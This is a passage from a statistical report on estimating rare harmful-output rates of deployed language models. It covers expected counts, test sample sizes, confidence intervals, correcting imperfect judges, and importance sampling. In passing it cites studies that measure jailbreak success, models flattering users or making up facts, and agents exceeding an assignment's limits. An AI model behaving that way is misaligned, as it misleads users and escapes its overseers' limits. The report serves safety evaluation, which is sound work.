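| 1 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 100% |

To find how many attempts bring the chance up to some level c, we solve the rule for N:

N = −ln(1 − c) / p̄.

The numerator is 0.051 for a chance of 5%, 0.693 for 50% and 3.00 for 95%. The next table includes two of the rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Its results are rounded.

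| Mean rate | Attempts for 5% | Attempts for 50% | Attempts for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 693 | 3,000 |
| 13.7 per 100,000 (violence) | 374 | 5,060 | 21,900 |
| 4.6 per 100,000 (extremism) | 1,120 | 15,100 | 65,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 51,300 | 693,000 | 3,000,000 |

At any mean rate, raising the chance of at least one event from 5% to 95% takes about 58 times as many attempts. A deployment is larger than a test by a much bigger factor, so a behaviour that would probably not appear in the test can be almost certain to appear within the first day of deployment.

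An error in the mean rate can greatly change the estimated chance of at least one event. An estimate of 0.3 for λ gives a chance of 26%, but if the true mean rate is ten times higher, the true chance is 95%. When λ is well above 5, even a twofold error in the mean rate hardly changes the answer.

Expected counts can be added across days, products or groups of users, but the chances of at least one event can't. If a model has a 10% chance of at least one event each day, its expected daily count is λ = −ln(0.9) = 0.105. Over seven days the expected count is 0.738, which gives a 52% chance of at least one event, rather than the 70% from adding the daily chances. This assumes that the days are independent, as they would be with fresh random prompts every day.

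### An expected count of 1 does not make an event certain

Reading "one event a day on average" as "an event every day" is a mistake. Angell and colleagues make a version of it in a footnote, where they approximate the daily chance of at least one event by the expected count. With two million queries a day instead of one million, the same approximation would give a probability of 2, which is impossible.

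When λ is 1 per day, the chance of no events in a day is 37%, of exactly one 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. A 30-day month therefore has, on average, about 11 days without an event and 8 days with two or more. A developer who sees two harmful outputs in one day has little reason to conclude that the model has become less safe, and a day with none isn't evidence that a new safeguard works.

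The same confusion is common with floods. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that 100 years is a long-term average and that the floods don't arrive at regular intervals. On one river in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house in the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of at least one such flood, and the rule gives the same figure with λ = 0.3. Over 100 years, λ is 1 and the chance is 63%.

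USGS now encourages people to describe a flood by its chance of occurring in one year, as in a "1-percent" flood, instead of by its recurrence interval. Similarly, a developer could report "a 63% chance of at least one event per day" alongside "one event per day on average". The two statements are equivalent if the count is Poisson, but the percentage is harder to mistake for a certainty.

### When to report the expected count or the expected harm

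If λ is below about 0.1, it is a good approximation of the chance of at least one event. It overstates the rule's figure by a fraction of roughly λ/2, which is 5% at λ = 0.1 and 0.5% at λ = 0.01. Uncertainty in the mean rate is usually far larger than this error.

Using λ also has the advantage that it remains an upper limit on the chance of at least one event when attempts aren't independent, such as when events share a cause or someone sends the same prompt repeatedly. The argument for this limit requires only that the count be at least 1 whenever an event occurs. The figure 1 − e^(−λ) isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit in these cases.

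For large λ, the chance of at least one event is accurate but no longer useful. At λ = 50, an event is practically certain, and it still is after a fix that halves the mean rate. The expected count shows the improvement, because it falls from 50 harmful outputs to 25. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) calculates expected incidents as query volume times the mean failure probability. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation and warns that correlated outputs could make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. The expected count doesn't require independence, because means add up whether or not the attempts are related.

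An expected count weights every event equally, which may not be appropriate. Broadwater counts any output that the judge doesn't label both safe and coherent as a failure, so a page of gibberish counts as much as a harmful answer. *RADE* (2026), a framework for comparing the costs and benefits of deployed language model systems, instead gives each class of failure its own probability per request and combines them into an expected cost.

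Ranking problems by the chance of at least one event can give a different order from ranking them by expected harm. Suppose that over a million attempts a model is expected to produce 20 minor events, each costing $100, and 0.05 severe events, each costing $1 million. The chance of at least one minor event is practically 100%, while the chance of at least one severe event is 4.9%. But the expected cost is $2,000 for the minor events and $50,000 for the severe ones, which is 25 times as much.

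Expected harm is more useful when each further event does about as much damage as the first and someone can put a value on that damage. *RADE* acknowledges that no one can put a value on some failures. The chance of at least one event is more useful when the first event does most of the damage, as it might if a model gave out working instructions for a weapon and the recipient published them. Jones and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they forecast the risk of a single failure.

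## Measuring the mean rate

The formulas for λ and for the chance of at least one event require a value for p̄. An evaluator has to estimate p̄ from a test, and even a very large test gives a wrong estimate if its prompts don't represent what people send.

### Drawing prompts in proportion to traffic

The mean rate weights each prompt by how often people send it, so a test should choose prompts with the same weights. The simplest way is to draw prompts at random from a log of real traffic, send each one to the model once, and divide the number of events by the number of prompts sent. The average of this fraction over all possible samples equals the mean rate for the traffic in the log.

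Removing duplicates from the log first distorts the estimate. If one prompt makes up 5% of traffic in a log of 10,000 distinct prompts, deduplication cuts its weight from 5% to 0.01%. Pinterest has the same problem with posts, since one post may get many views and another none. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of views that went to violating content rather than the share of posts that violate a policy.

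The test should also run the model with the settings it will have in deployment. Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to make scores less noisy, but Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because it can change the mean. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly varies evenly between 1/3 and 1, so its mean score is 2/3. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, and the mean rises to 3/4. For rare harmful outputs, lowering the temperature would usually reduce the measured rate instead. In the two-group example, even a vulnerable prompt triggers the event only one time in ten, so a test at temperature 0 would probably find no events.

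### New prompts or repeated outputs

Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random and samples k outputs for each. For a prompt with success probability p, the fraction of its k outputs that are events has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/k. The value of p also varies from one drawn prompt to the next, with variance Var(p). By the law of total variance these two parts add up, so the variance for one prompt is Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/k, where E is the average over the population. Averaging over m independent prompts divides this by m:

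variance of the estimate = Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk).

Miller derives the same split. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. Repeating a prompt reduces only the prediction noise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses statistical models that split the variance and also estimate the difficulty of each test item.

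If the evaluator has a fixed total of n = mk outputs, the second term is E[p(1 − p)]/n for any choice of m and k, while the first term is k·Var(p)/n, which grows with k. The variance is therefore lowest with one output per prompt, when it equals p̄(1 − p̄)/n and does not depend on the spread of the success probabilities.

In the two-group example, Var(p) is 0.000099 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.0009. With 10,000 prompts and one output each, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.0003, about a third of the true mean rate of 0.001. With 100 prompts and 100 outputs each, the standard error is 0.0010, as large as the rate. The chance that none of the 100 prompts is vulnerable is 37%, in which case the evaluator sees 10,000 harmless outputs and estimates a rate of zero. With 10,000 different prompts, the chance of seeing no events is about 1 in 22,000.

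Survey statisticians express this loss as a *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives Kish's formula for it, which is 1 + ρ(k − 1) in this report's notation. Here ρ is the correlation between two outputs for the same prompt, equal to Var(p)/(p̄(1 − p̄)). In the example, ρ is 0.099 and the design effect is 10.8, so the 10,000 repeated outputs estimate the mean rate about as precisely as 925 outputs from different prompts.

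The best way to estimate the average rate from 10,000 outputs is to sample one output from each of 10,000 different prompts. This seems to conflict with Angell and colleagues, who criticise evaluations that sample only one or a few outputs per prompt and warn of a false sense of security. Their criticism is right if the aim is to find out whether a particular prompt is safe, because one refusal is weak evidence that it is.

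Wang argues for repeats in comparisons between two models. Similar models tend to struggle with the same questions, so much of the data noise cancels when both answer the same set. The remaining noise is mostly prediction noise, which repeats reduce. The data noise doesn't cancel in an estimate of a single model's absolute rate.

Repeats can also be worthwhile if prompts are expensive, for example because experts write them by hand. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one more output, the variance for a given budget is lowest when k is about √(c·E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)). In the two-group example with c = 10, that is 9 or 10 outputs per prompt. Prompts from a traffic log cost almost nothing, so their cost is rarely a reason to repeat them.

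### Intervals for a small number of events

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation that fails for rare events. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that with no events the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. A larger test doesn't help if the event is correspondingly rarer. Whenever the expected number of events is 1, there is a 37% chance of no events, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate at most 63% of the time. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) gives the same warning about rare engineering failures, even for very large samples.

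The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the approximation. Its upper limit is the mean rate at which the chance of seeing the observed number of events or fewer is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing that number or more is 2.5%. When p̄ is small, the evaluator can instead treat the count as Poisson. The same construction then gives limits on the expected number of events in the test, and dividing these by the number of test attempts gives nearly the same limits for p̄.

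| Events in the test | 95% interval for the expected count | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 6.30 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 10.51 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 16.96 |

If a test of 10,000 random prompts produces 10 events, the interval for the mean rate is 0.00048 to 0.00184. Across this interval, the chance of at least one event in the next 1,000 attempts ranges from 38% to 84%.

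The first row gives the *rule of three*. If n attempts produce no events, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the mean rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events in n attempts. Solving (1 − p̄)^n = 0.05 gives p̄ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. After 10,000 attempts with no events, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the mean rate is below 3 in 10,000. The upper limit of the two-sided interval is higher, about 3.69/n, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

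Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and recommend either the Wilson interval (an improved normal approximation) or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. The one-sided Bayesian limit after zero events is also about 3/n. But they tested the methods on at most 100 questions, with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the Wilson interval does much worse near zero. Its lower limit after one event corresponds to an expected count of 0.177. If the true expected count is just below that, there is a 16% chance of at least one event, in which case the interval misses the true value. For rare events, the extra width of Clopper–Pearson is worth accepting.

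### Why unequal prompts do not invalidate the intervals

If prompts are drawn at random and each gets one output, the number of harmful outputs is exactly binomial, even if some prompts are much more likely than others to produce one. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the mean rate therefore needs no adjustment.

For a fixed list with one output per prompt, the interval tends to be wider than necessary. An upper limit is too low only when the test produces far fewer events than expected. By Hoeffding's theorem, this is most likely when all prompts have the same chance of producing an event, so a limit that allows for that case covers all the others.

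The extra width can be large. Suppose 10 prompts on a list of 10,000 succeed with probability 0.9 and the others never do. Almost every run of the list gives between 7 and 10 events, and the count has a standard deviation of 0.95. A binomial count with the same mean has a standard deviation of 3, so after 9 events the binomial interval for the expected count runs from 4.1 to 17.1.

Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, found one exception that several earlier papers had missed. After exactly one event, the usual one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.0513/n, but for a fixed list it should be 0.05/n. The usual limit's true confidence is still at least 94.8%. They also prove that 95% upper limits are valid for any fixed list, except when nearly every attempt succeeds. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, they show, is valid at any confidence level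 of 50% or more. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) gives a formula for the best lower limit at any confidence level.

Other intervals may not have this property. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) lists refinements of Clopper–Pearson that are often shorter and still exact for a binomial count. But that exactness does not guarantee the property. Mattner and Tasto show that a Sterne-type interval, which is also exact for a binomial count, fails for a fixed list of only two prompts.

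An interval for a fixed list of prompts describes only that list. This is enough when the list itself is what matters, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public. But in deployment, users send prompts that aren't on the list, and no interval for a benchmark average accounts for the difference between the benchmark and real traffic.

### Repeated outputs and related prompts

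Outputs for the same prompt share its success probability, so an evaluator can't treat them as independent draws. Miller warns against calculating one pooled standard error across all the outputs. He recommends averaging the outputs for each prompt, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

Suppose 100 prompts with 100 outputs each produce 10 events, all from one prompt. The pooled calculation gives the interval above, from 0.00048 to 0.00184. The correct calculation uses one rate per prompt, so the data are 99 zeros and one value of 0.1. Their mean is still 0.001, but the standard error is also 0.001, more than three times the pooled figure.

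The same correction applies to prompts in related groups, such as several turns from one conversation. The result is a *clustered standard error*. On DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text, Miller found it was three times as large as the naive standard error.

Clustered standard errors need many clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, because with fewer the estimated standard errors tend to be too small. For rare events, even 100 prompts are too few if only one of them has produced an event. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals based on the normal approximation failed in small tests.

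After a clean test, the evaluator can still give a guaranteed upper limit on the mean rate. In the worst case, a fraction p̄ of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, so repeating a prompt adds no information. The chance of a clean test on m prompts is then (1 − p̄)^m, which gives an upper limit of about 3/m. For 100 prompts with 100 outputs each, this limit is 3%, whereas applying the rule of three to all 10,000 outputs would give 0.03%. In the two-group example, the true rate is 0.1% and the test is clean 37% of the time, so the 0.03% limit would be wrong at least that often.

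### What a strong safety claim costs

A developer might want to say, with 95% confidence, that the chance of any event in the next N attempts is below 5%. That chance corresponds to an expected count of −ln(0.95) = 0.0513, so the mean rate has to be below 0.0513/N. A clean test of n attempts gives an upper limit of 3.00/n. Setting 3.00/n equal to 0.0513/N gives

n ≈ 58N.

The test has to be 58 times as large as the deployment it covers and produce no events. For one day of a service that answers a billion messages, that means 58 billion test attempts without an event. If the test produces one event, it has to be 92 times as large as the deployment, and with two events, 123 times as large.

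Weaker claims require fewer clean attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 50% takes about 4.3N, while showing that it is below 1% takes about 298N.

A model can be well within the requirement and still fail the test. If the true chance of an event in N attempts is 1%, one-fifth of the allowed chance, a test of 58N attempts will produce 0.59 events on average and has a 44% chance of producing at least one. Developers who want a good model to pass reliably need a larger test that allows a few events.

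Estimating a low rate precisely also takes many samples. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% requires about ten million samples. Evaluators of large deployments therefore need to either use methods that don't rely on counting events directly or make a much weaker claim.

### Combining groups by their share of traffic

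Many test sets contain only harmful requests, which make up a small part of real traffic. The evaluator can still use these sets by dividing traffic into groups, measuring the mean rate in each, and weighting each rate by the group's share of traffic. Suppose a developer has the following results, with one output per prompt.

| Group | Share of traffic | Test result | Expected events per million attempts |
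|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1 in 1,000 | 10 events in 5,000 | 2 |
| Requests with jailbreak wording | 1 in 100,000 | 100 events in 1,000 | 1 |
| Everything else | the rest | 0 events in 300,000 | 0 |

The estimate is 3 events per million attempts. For 100,000 attempts, λ is 0.3 and the chance of at least one event is 26%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the group with no events. By the rule of three, its rate could be as high as 1 in 100,000, which would add 10 events per million, more than three times the whole estimate. Testing more harmful requests wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. To get an upper limit for the total with at least 95% confidence, the evaluator can add 98.3% limits for the three groups. Adding 95% limits doesn't guarantee this, because each has its own 5% chance of being wrong. Using 98.3% limits raises the factor of 3 in the rule of three to 4.1.

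An error in a group's traffic share causes a proportional error in its contribution to λ. If plain harmful requests are 1 in 200 prompts, five times the assumed share, they contribute 10 events per million instead of 2. For 100,000 attempts, λ is then 1.1 and the chance of at least one event is 67%, even if every success rate in the table is correct.

The adversarial share can easily be less certain than the success rate. In the second row, 100 events in 1,000 attempts put the success rate between 8% and 12%. Finding two adversarial prompts in a sample of 200,000 would put the share anywhere from 0.12 to 3.6 in 100,000, a thirtyfold range. The share can also change after release if attackers become interested in the model. Wang and colleagues therefore treat it as an adjustable parameter and estimate the probability of a violation at several values, which is more informative than a single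 figure based on a guess.

An evaluator with access to a traffic log can also sample risky prompts more often and correct for the oversampling. Pinterest chooses posts for review partly by a risk score from its safety models. Dobi and colleagues weight each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the score affects the precision of the estimate without biasing it. Every post needs a nonzero chance of selection, including those with low scores or no score.

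Suppose a classifier flags exactly the vulnerable prompts in the two-group example, which make up 1% of traffic. If half of a 10,000-prompt test comes from the flagged prompts and half from the rest, the standard error falls from 0.0003 to 0.00004. If the classifier misses a tenth of the vulnerable prompts and flags the same number of harmless ones instead, the standard error is about 0.00015, because an event among the unflagged prompts counts 99 times as much in the estimate as one among the flagged prompts.

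### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true events that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other outputs that it leaves unflagged. Its false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

For rare events, the judge's false-positive rate matters most. Suppose 1 output in 100,000 is truly harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Among a million outputs, the judge flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the flags are false, and the flag rate is about 100 times the true rate. Over 1,000 attempts, the true chance of at least one harmful output is 1%, but an evaluator who used the flag rate as p̄ would calculate 64%. Dobi and colleagues describe a milder case in which the true rate and the false-positive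 rate are both 0.1%, so about half of the flags are false.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them. Write s for the sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and q for the flag rate. True events contribute s·p̄ to the flag rate and other outputs contribute f(1 − p̄), so

q = s·p̄ + f(1 − p̄), and therefore p̄ = (q − f)/(s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, a standard correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for model judges, with s and f estimated from outputs that people have also labelled.

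At low rates the correction is unstable because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, q is 0.001009 and f is 0.001. If the evaluator's estimate of f is 5% too high, the corrected rate is negative, and if it is 5% too low, the corrected rate is 6.6 times the true one. Estimating f with a typical error of even 5% requires about 400 false positives, so people must label about 400,000 harmless outputs.

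*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares using human labels to measure a judge's error rates with using the same number of labels to measure the event rate directly, without a judge. Under the paper's condition, a judge with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity is the better option only if the true rate is above about 0.1%, even when the judge can label unlimited outputs for free. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it is better to have people label outputs directly.

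The same difficulty arises when the correction is built into a test of a safety threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation for q to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flag rate. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the evaluator would have to distinguish a flag rate of 0.001009 from the 0.001 that a perfectly safe model would produce. Even with f known exactly, the evaluator would need more than 30 million outputs for that difference to reach 1.6 standard errors. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, used a judge that flagged too much. It reports the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, alongside the uncorrected estimate and a lower bound from violations that a program could verify.

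A judge can also miss events. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. It flagged nothing on one dataset, but a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity, s, from independent human checks. The flag rate is at least s·p̄, so the rule of three becomes 3/(sn). If s is 0.2, the previous calculation requires 292N clean attempts instead of 58N.

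### Checking flags by hand

For rare events, having people check every flag is usually better than subtracting an estimated number of false ones. In the example with a million outputs, reviewers would read about 1,009 flagged outputs and confirm 9 events, so the calculation no longer needs the false-positive rate. Dividing 9 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct rate of 10 events per million. Dividing the Poisson interval for 9 events by 0.9 gives a range of 4.6 to 19 per million, before allowing for uncertainty about the sensitivity.

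Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged outputs to find kinds of harm that the judge misses. This sample can't measure rare misses precisely. If 10,000 unflagged outputs contain no events, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3 in 10,000, which allows 300 missed events in the million, although the true number is 1. Reviewers can sample more heavily from outputs that the judge scored just below its threshold, where misses are more likely, and apply the same inverse weighting that Pinterest uses for posts.

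Estimating the judge's sensitivity requires separate data, but not a representative sample of traffic. An evaluator could collect 200 known harmful outputs and count how many the judge flags. Lee and colleagues show that error rates from such a set remain valid for the Rogan–Gladen correction even if harmful outputs are far more common in it than in the test, provided the judge is as likely to flag each kind of output in one as in the other. If the 200 examples are blatant and the harmful outputs in real traffic are subtle, that condition fails and the measured sensitivity will be too high. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate error rates on outputs drawn by the same sampling scheme as the main measurement, which is more representative but yields few harmful outputs when the rate is low.

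Human reviewers make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's measured sensitivity then describes its agreement with the reviewers, and their errors carry over into the corrected rate. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1 in 100 of the 1,000 false flags, they add 10 spurious events to the 9 real ones. Taking a majority vote of three reviewers on each flag would reduce the spurious events to about 0.3, if the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

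## Rates too small to count directly

If 1 prompt in 100,000 succeeds on half of its attempts and the rest never succeed, the mean rate is 0.5/100,000, or 5 in a million. Over a million random attempts, the expected number of events, λ, is 5, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Yet there is a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 random prompts will include none of the prompts that can succeed.

The test average is still unbiased. With one output per prompt, the test finds no events 99.5% of the time, and the estimate is zero. In nearly all other cases it finds one event, and the estimate is 0.001, 200 times too high. These errors cancel over many tests, but an evaluator runs only one, and the estimate from that test will almost certainly be too low. If the test finds no events, the rule of three still gives a valid upper limit of 0.003, but this is 600 times the true rate. For a million attempts,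 it allows λ to be anything up to 3,000.

Sampling more outputs for each prompt doesn't help. Even if the evaluator knew the exact success probability of each of the 1,000 prompts, the standard error of their average would be 0.00005, ten times the mean rate. The evaluator would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including the dangerous prompt.

Now suppose that every prompt succeeds 5 times in a million. The mean rate is the same, and a test of 1,000 attempts is just as likely to find nothing. But here the evaluator could learn the rate from any single prompt, using a method for measuring small probabilities such as *importance sampling*. This method can't help with dangerous prompts that are missing from the test, so the evaluator has to extrapolate to those from the prompts in the test. Real traffic probably includes both prompts that rarely succeed and dangerous prompts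 that the test misses.

### Measuring one prompt's small probability

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws outputs from a substitute model that produces the event more often than the deployed model does, then corrects for the difference. For a given prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the deployed model produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the substitute does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as an event and 0 if not. The evaluator draws k outputs from the substitute and calculates

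estimate of p_i = (1/k) · Σ h(x_j) · P(x_j)/Q(x_j).

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the output's *weight*. If the substitute is 1,000 times as likely as the deployed model to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of an event.

The estimate is unbiased because Q cancels. The substitute produces x with probability Q(x), so the average contribution of one draw is

Σ Q(x) · h(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) · h(x) = p_i,

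where the sums run over all possible outputs. The cancellation requires Q(x) to be above zero for every harmful output that the deployed model can produce. If the substitute can never produce one of them, the estimate leaves it out.

Suppose the deployed model gives harmful reply A with probability 0.00002, gives harmful reply B with probability 0.00008, and otherwise refuses. Its total chance of a harmful reply is 0.0001, so 500 plain samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. Now suppose a substitute model gives A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.4. Each reply's weight is its probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the substitute, which is 0.0002 for both. About 250 of 500 outputs from the substitute would be harmful, giving an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Plain sampling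 would need five million outputs for the same precision.

The ideal substitute would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the deployed model does. Every weight would then equal p_i, so a single draw would give p_i exactly. Building it would require already knowing p_i, so evaluators have to use an approximation.

### When a few large weights dominate

Another substitute might give A with probability 0.5 but B with probability only 0.0001. The weight of A is then 0.00004 and the weight of B is 0.8. In 95% of tests with 500 outputs, B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In most of the other tests, B appears once, and the estimate jumps to 0.0016, 16 times the true value. The estimator is unbiased, but its estimates are usually too low, like the average over 1,000 prompts in the opening example.

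A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. When calculated over the harmful outputs, it equals the number of those outputs if the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if a single output supplies nearly the whole estimate. In the example it is 1.03 when B appears once, so the evaluator knows not to trust the result. When B doesn't appear, it is about 250, which looks excellent even though the estimate is five times too low. An evaluator therefore has good reason to reject an estimate with a low effective sample size, but can't conclude from a high one that the substitute covers every kind of harmful reply.

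*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models are especially prone to this problem. An output's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the deployed model gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability 3% higher than the substitute does, the weight is 1.03^200, or about 370. For 2,000 tokens it is more than 10^25. Long reasoning before an answer could therefore make the weights much less stable.

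### How well importance sampling has worked

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the success probabilities of the 313 StrongREJECT queries, with 1,000 outputs per query from a less safe version of each model. They compared the results with estimates from plain sampling of 10,000 outputs. Importance sampling reached the same estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 0.0001. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts in reply to innocuous but leading questions. Importance sampling had a greater advantage for the rarer of these behaviours.

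The method needs the model's weights, both to make the substitute and to calculate the probability of each output. A developer has these, but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model does not. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and to conversations, where it would need a simulated user, but they tested it only on single-turn prompts with models that don't reason first.

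Their accuracy check provides little evidence about the smallest probabilities, because it left out queries with no harmful outputs among the 10,000 plain samples. A query with a true probability of 2 in 100,000 has an 18% chance of producing at least one harmful output, in which case the plain estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, or at least five times too high. The check excludes the other 82% of such queries. Some of the importance sampling estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. An estimate that small could mean the event is extremely unlikely, or that the substitute missed the most likely ways for it to happen.

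In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the method again on Llama-3.1-8B and got worse results, averaged over five runs of 1,024 samples each. The last column below is the typical error of plain sampling with the same number of outputs, calculated from the reference probability.

| Kind of request | Reference probability | Error of Angell and colleagues' method | Effective sample size | Typical error of plain sampling |
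|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 5.9 | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 4.7 | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 1.0 | 28% |

The effective sample sizes are very low, so an evaluator would have had reason to distrust all three estimates. The substitute was probably a poor choice. For the disinformation request, only 2.3% of the substitute's outputs were harmful, slightly less than for the original model, so it gave no advantage to offset the uneven weights. These events are also common enough to count directly. The results show that the method can be worse than plain sampling when the substitute is bad, but they don't refute it for rarer events.

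Yang and colleagues raise another difficulty. Angell and colleagues need some harmful outputs to build and tune the substitute, and if the event is rare enough, finding those is itself a rare-event problem. Yang and colleagues' own method doesn't need such examples. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events below one in ten million on GPT-2, 128 samples gave a 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 16. That is impressive for so few samples, but the models are small, and the rarest events concerned the presence of particular tokens, which is much easier to check than harm.

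The evaluator can estimate the mean rate p̄ without a precise estimate for every prompt. It is enough to sample 1,000 random prompts, draw one output per prompt from a good substitute, and average the weighted results. This average is an unbiased estimate of p̄, and its standard error would be about 3% if every prompt were like the one in the first worked example. Drawing more outputs per prompt helps the evaluator check the weights and extrapolate, since extrapolation requires the individual success probabilities.

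### Sampling without a substitute model

Liu and colleagues' alternative, called Weighted Ensemble, draws every token from the deployed model. It starts many outputs at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause it groups similar partial outputs, then copies some in small groups and drops some in crowded ones. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups. The estimate is more precise when the groups separate partial outputs by how likely they are to end in the event.

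On the three requests in the table, the best version had errors of 14%, 16% and 26%, which is better than the other method but not clearly better than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues also tested a much rarer event, a toxic story from a small model, which has a probability of about 1 in 80,000. They estimate that the better versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for this event. The reference probability comes from only 13 occurrences in about a million outputs, so it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. All the average estimates they report fall inside that range except the one with random groups, so this test can't show which method is most accurate.

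Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted, and reused their existing outputs. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, because its substitute favoured stories that met the old definition. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that formed groups from the model's internal representations stayed within about 2% at the lowest threshold.

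*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain, a sequence of outputs in which each is a modified version of the last. The program cuts the current output at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme scores. It combines chains with different degrees of bias toward extreme scores, then weights the outputs to undo that bias. The weights depend only on the scores, because the model's probabilities cancel.

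Dorman and colleagues applied this to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They measured how often its stories were very hard to read or had unusually high or low probability, so their results are not direct evidence about harm. Yang and colleagues, who propose a rival method, found that the chains never reached events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Small edits to one output may not lead to a very different kind of output that also counts as an event.

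Wu and Hilton's earlier *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts instead of the outputs. It estimated how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's most probable next token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling over prompts was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both were better than plain sampling.

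Sampling over prompts can find dangerous prompts that an ordinary test would miss, but it requires a formula for the probability of each prompt. Wu and Hilton had such a formula because they used artificial prompts with independent tokens, but real traffic has none. The events they studied were also single tokens, which a developer could block.

ARC is nonetheless interested in methods that don't need to find an example of the event. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular code, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. Treating the codes as random would immediately give the correct probability.

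### Extrapolating to prompts outside the test

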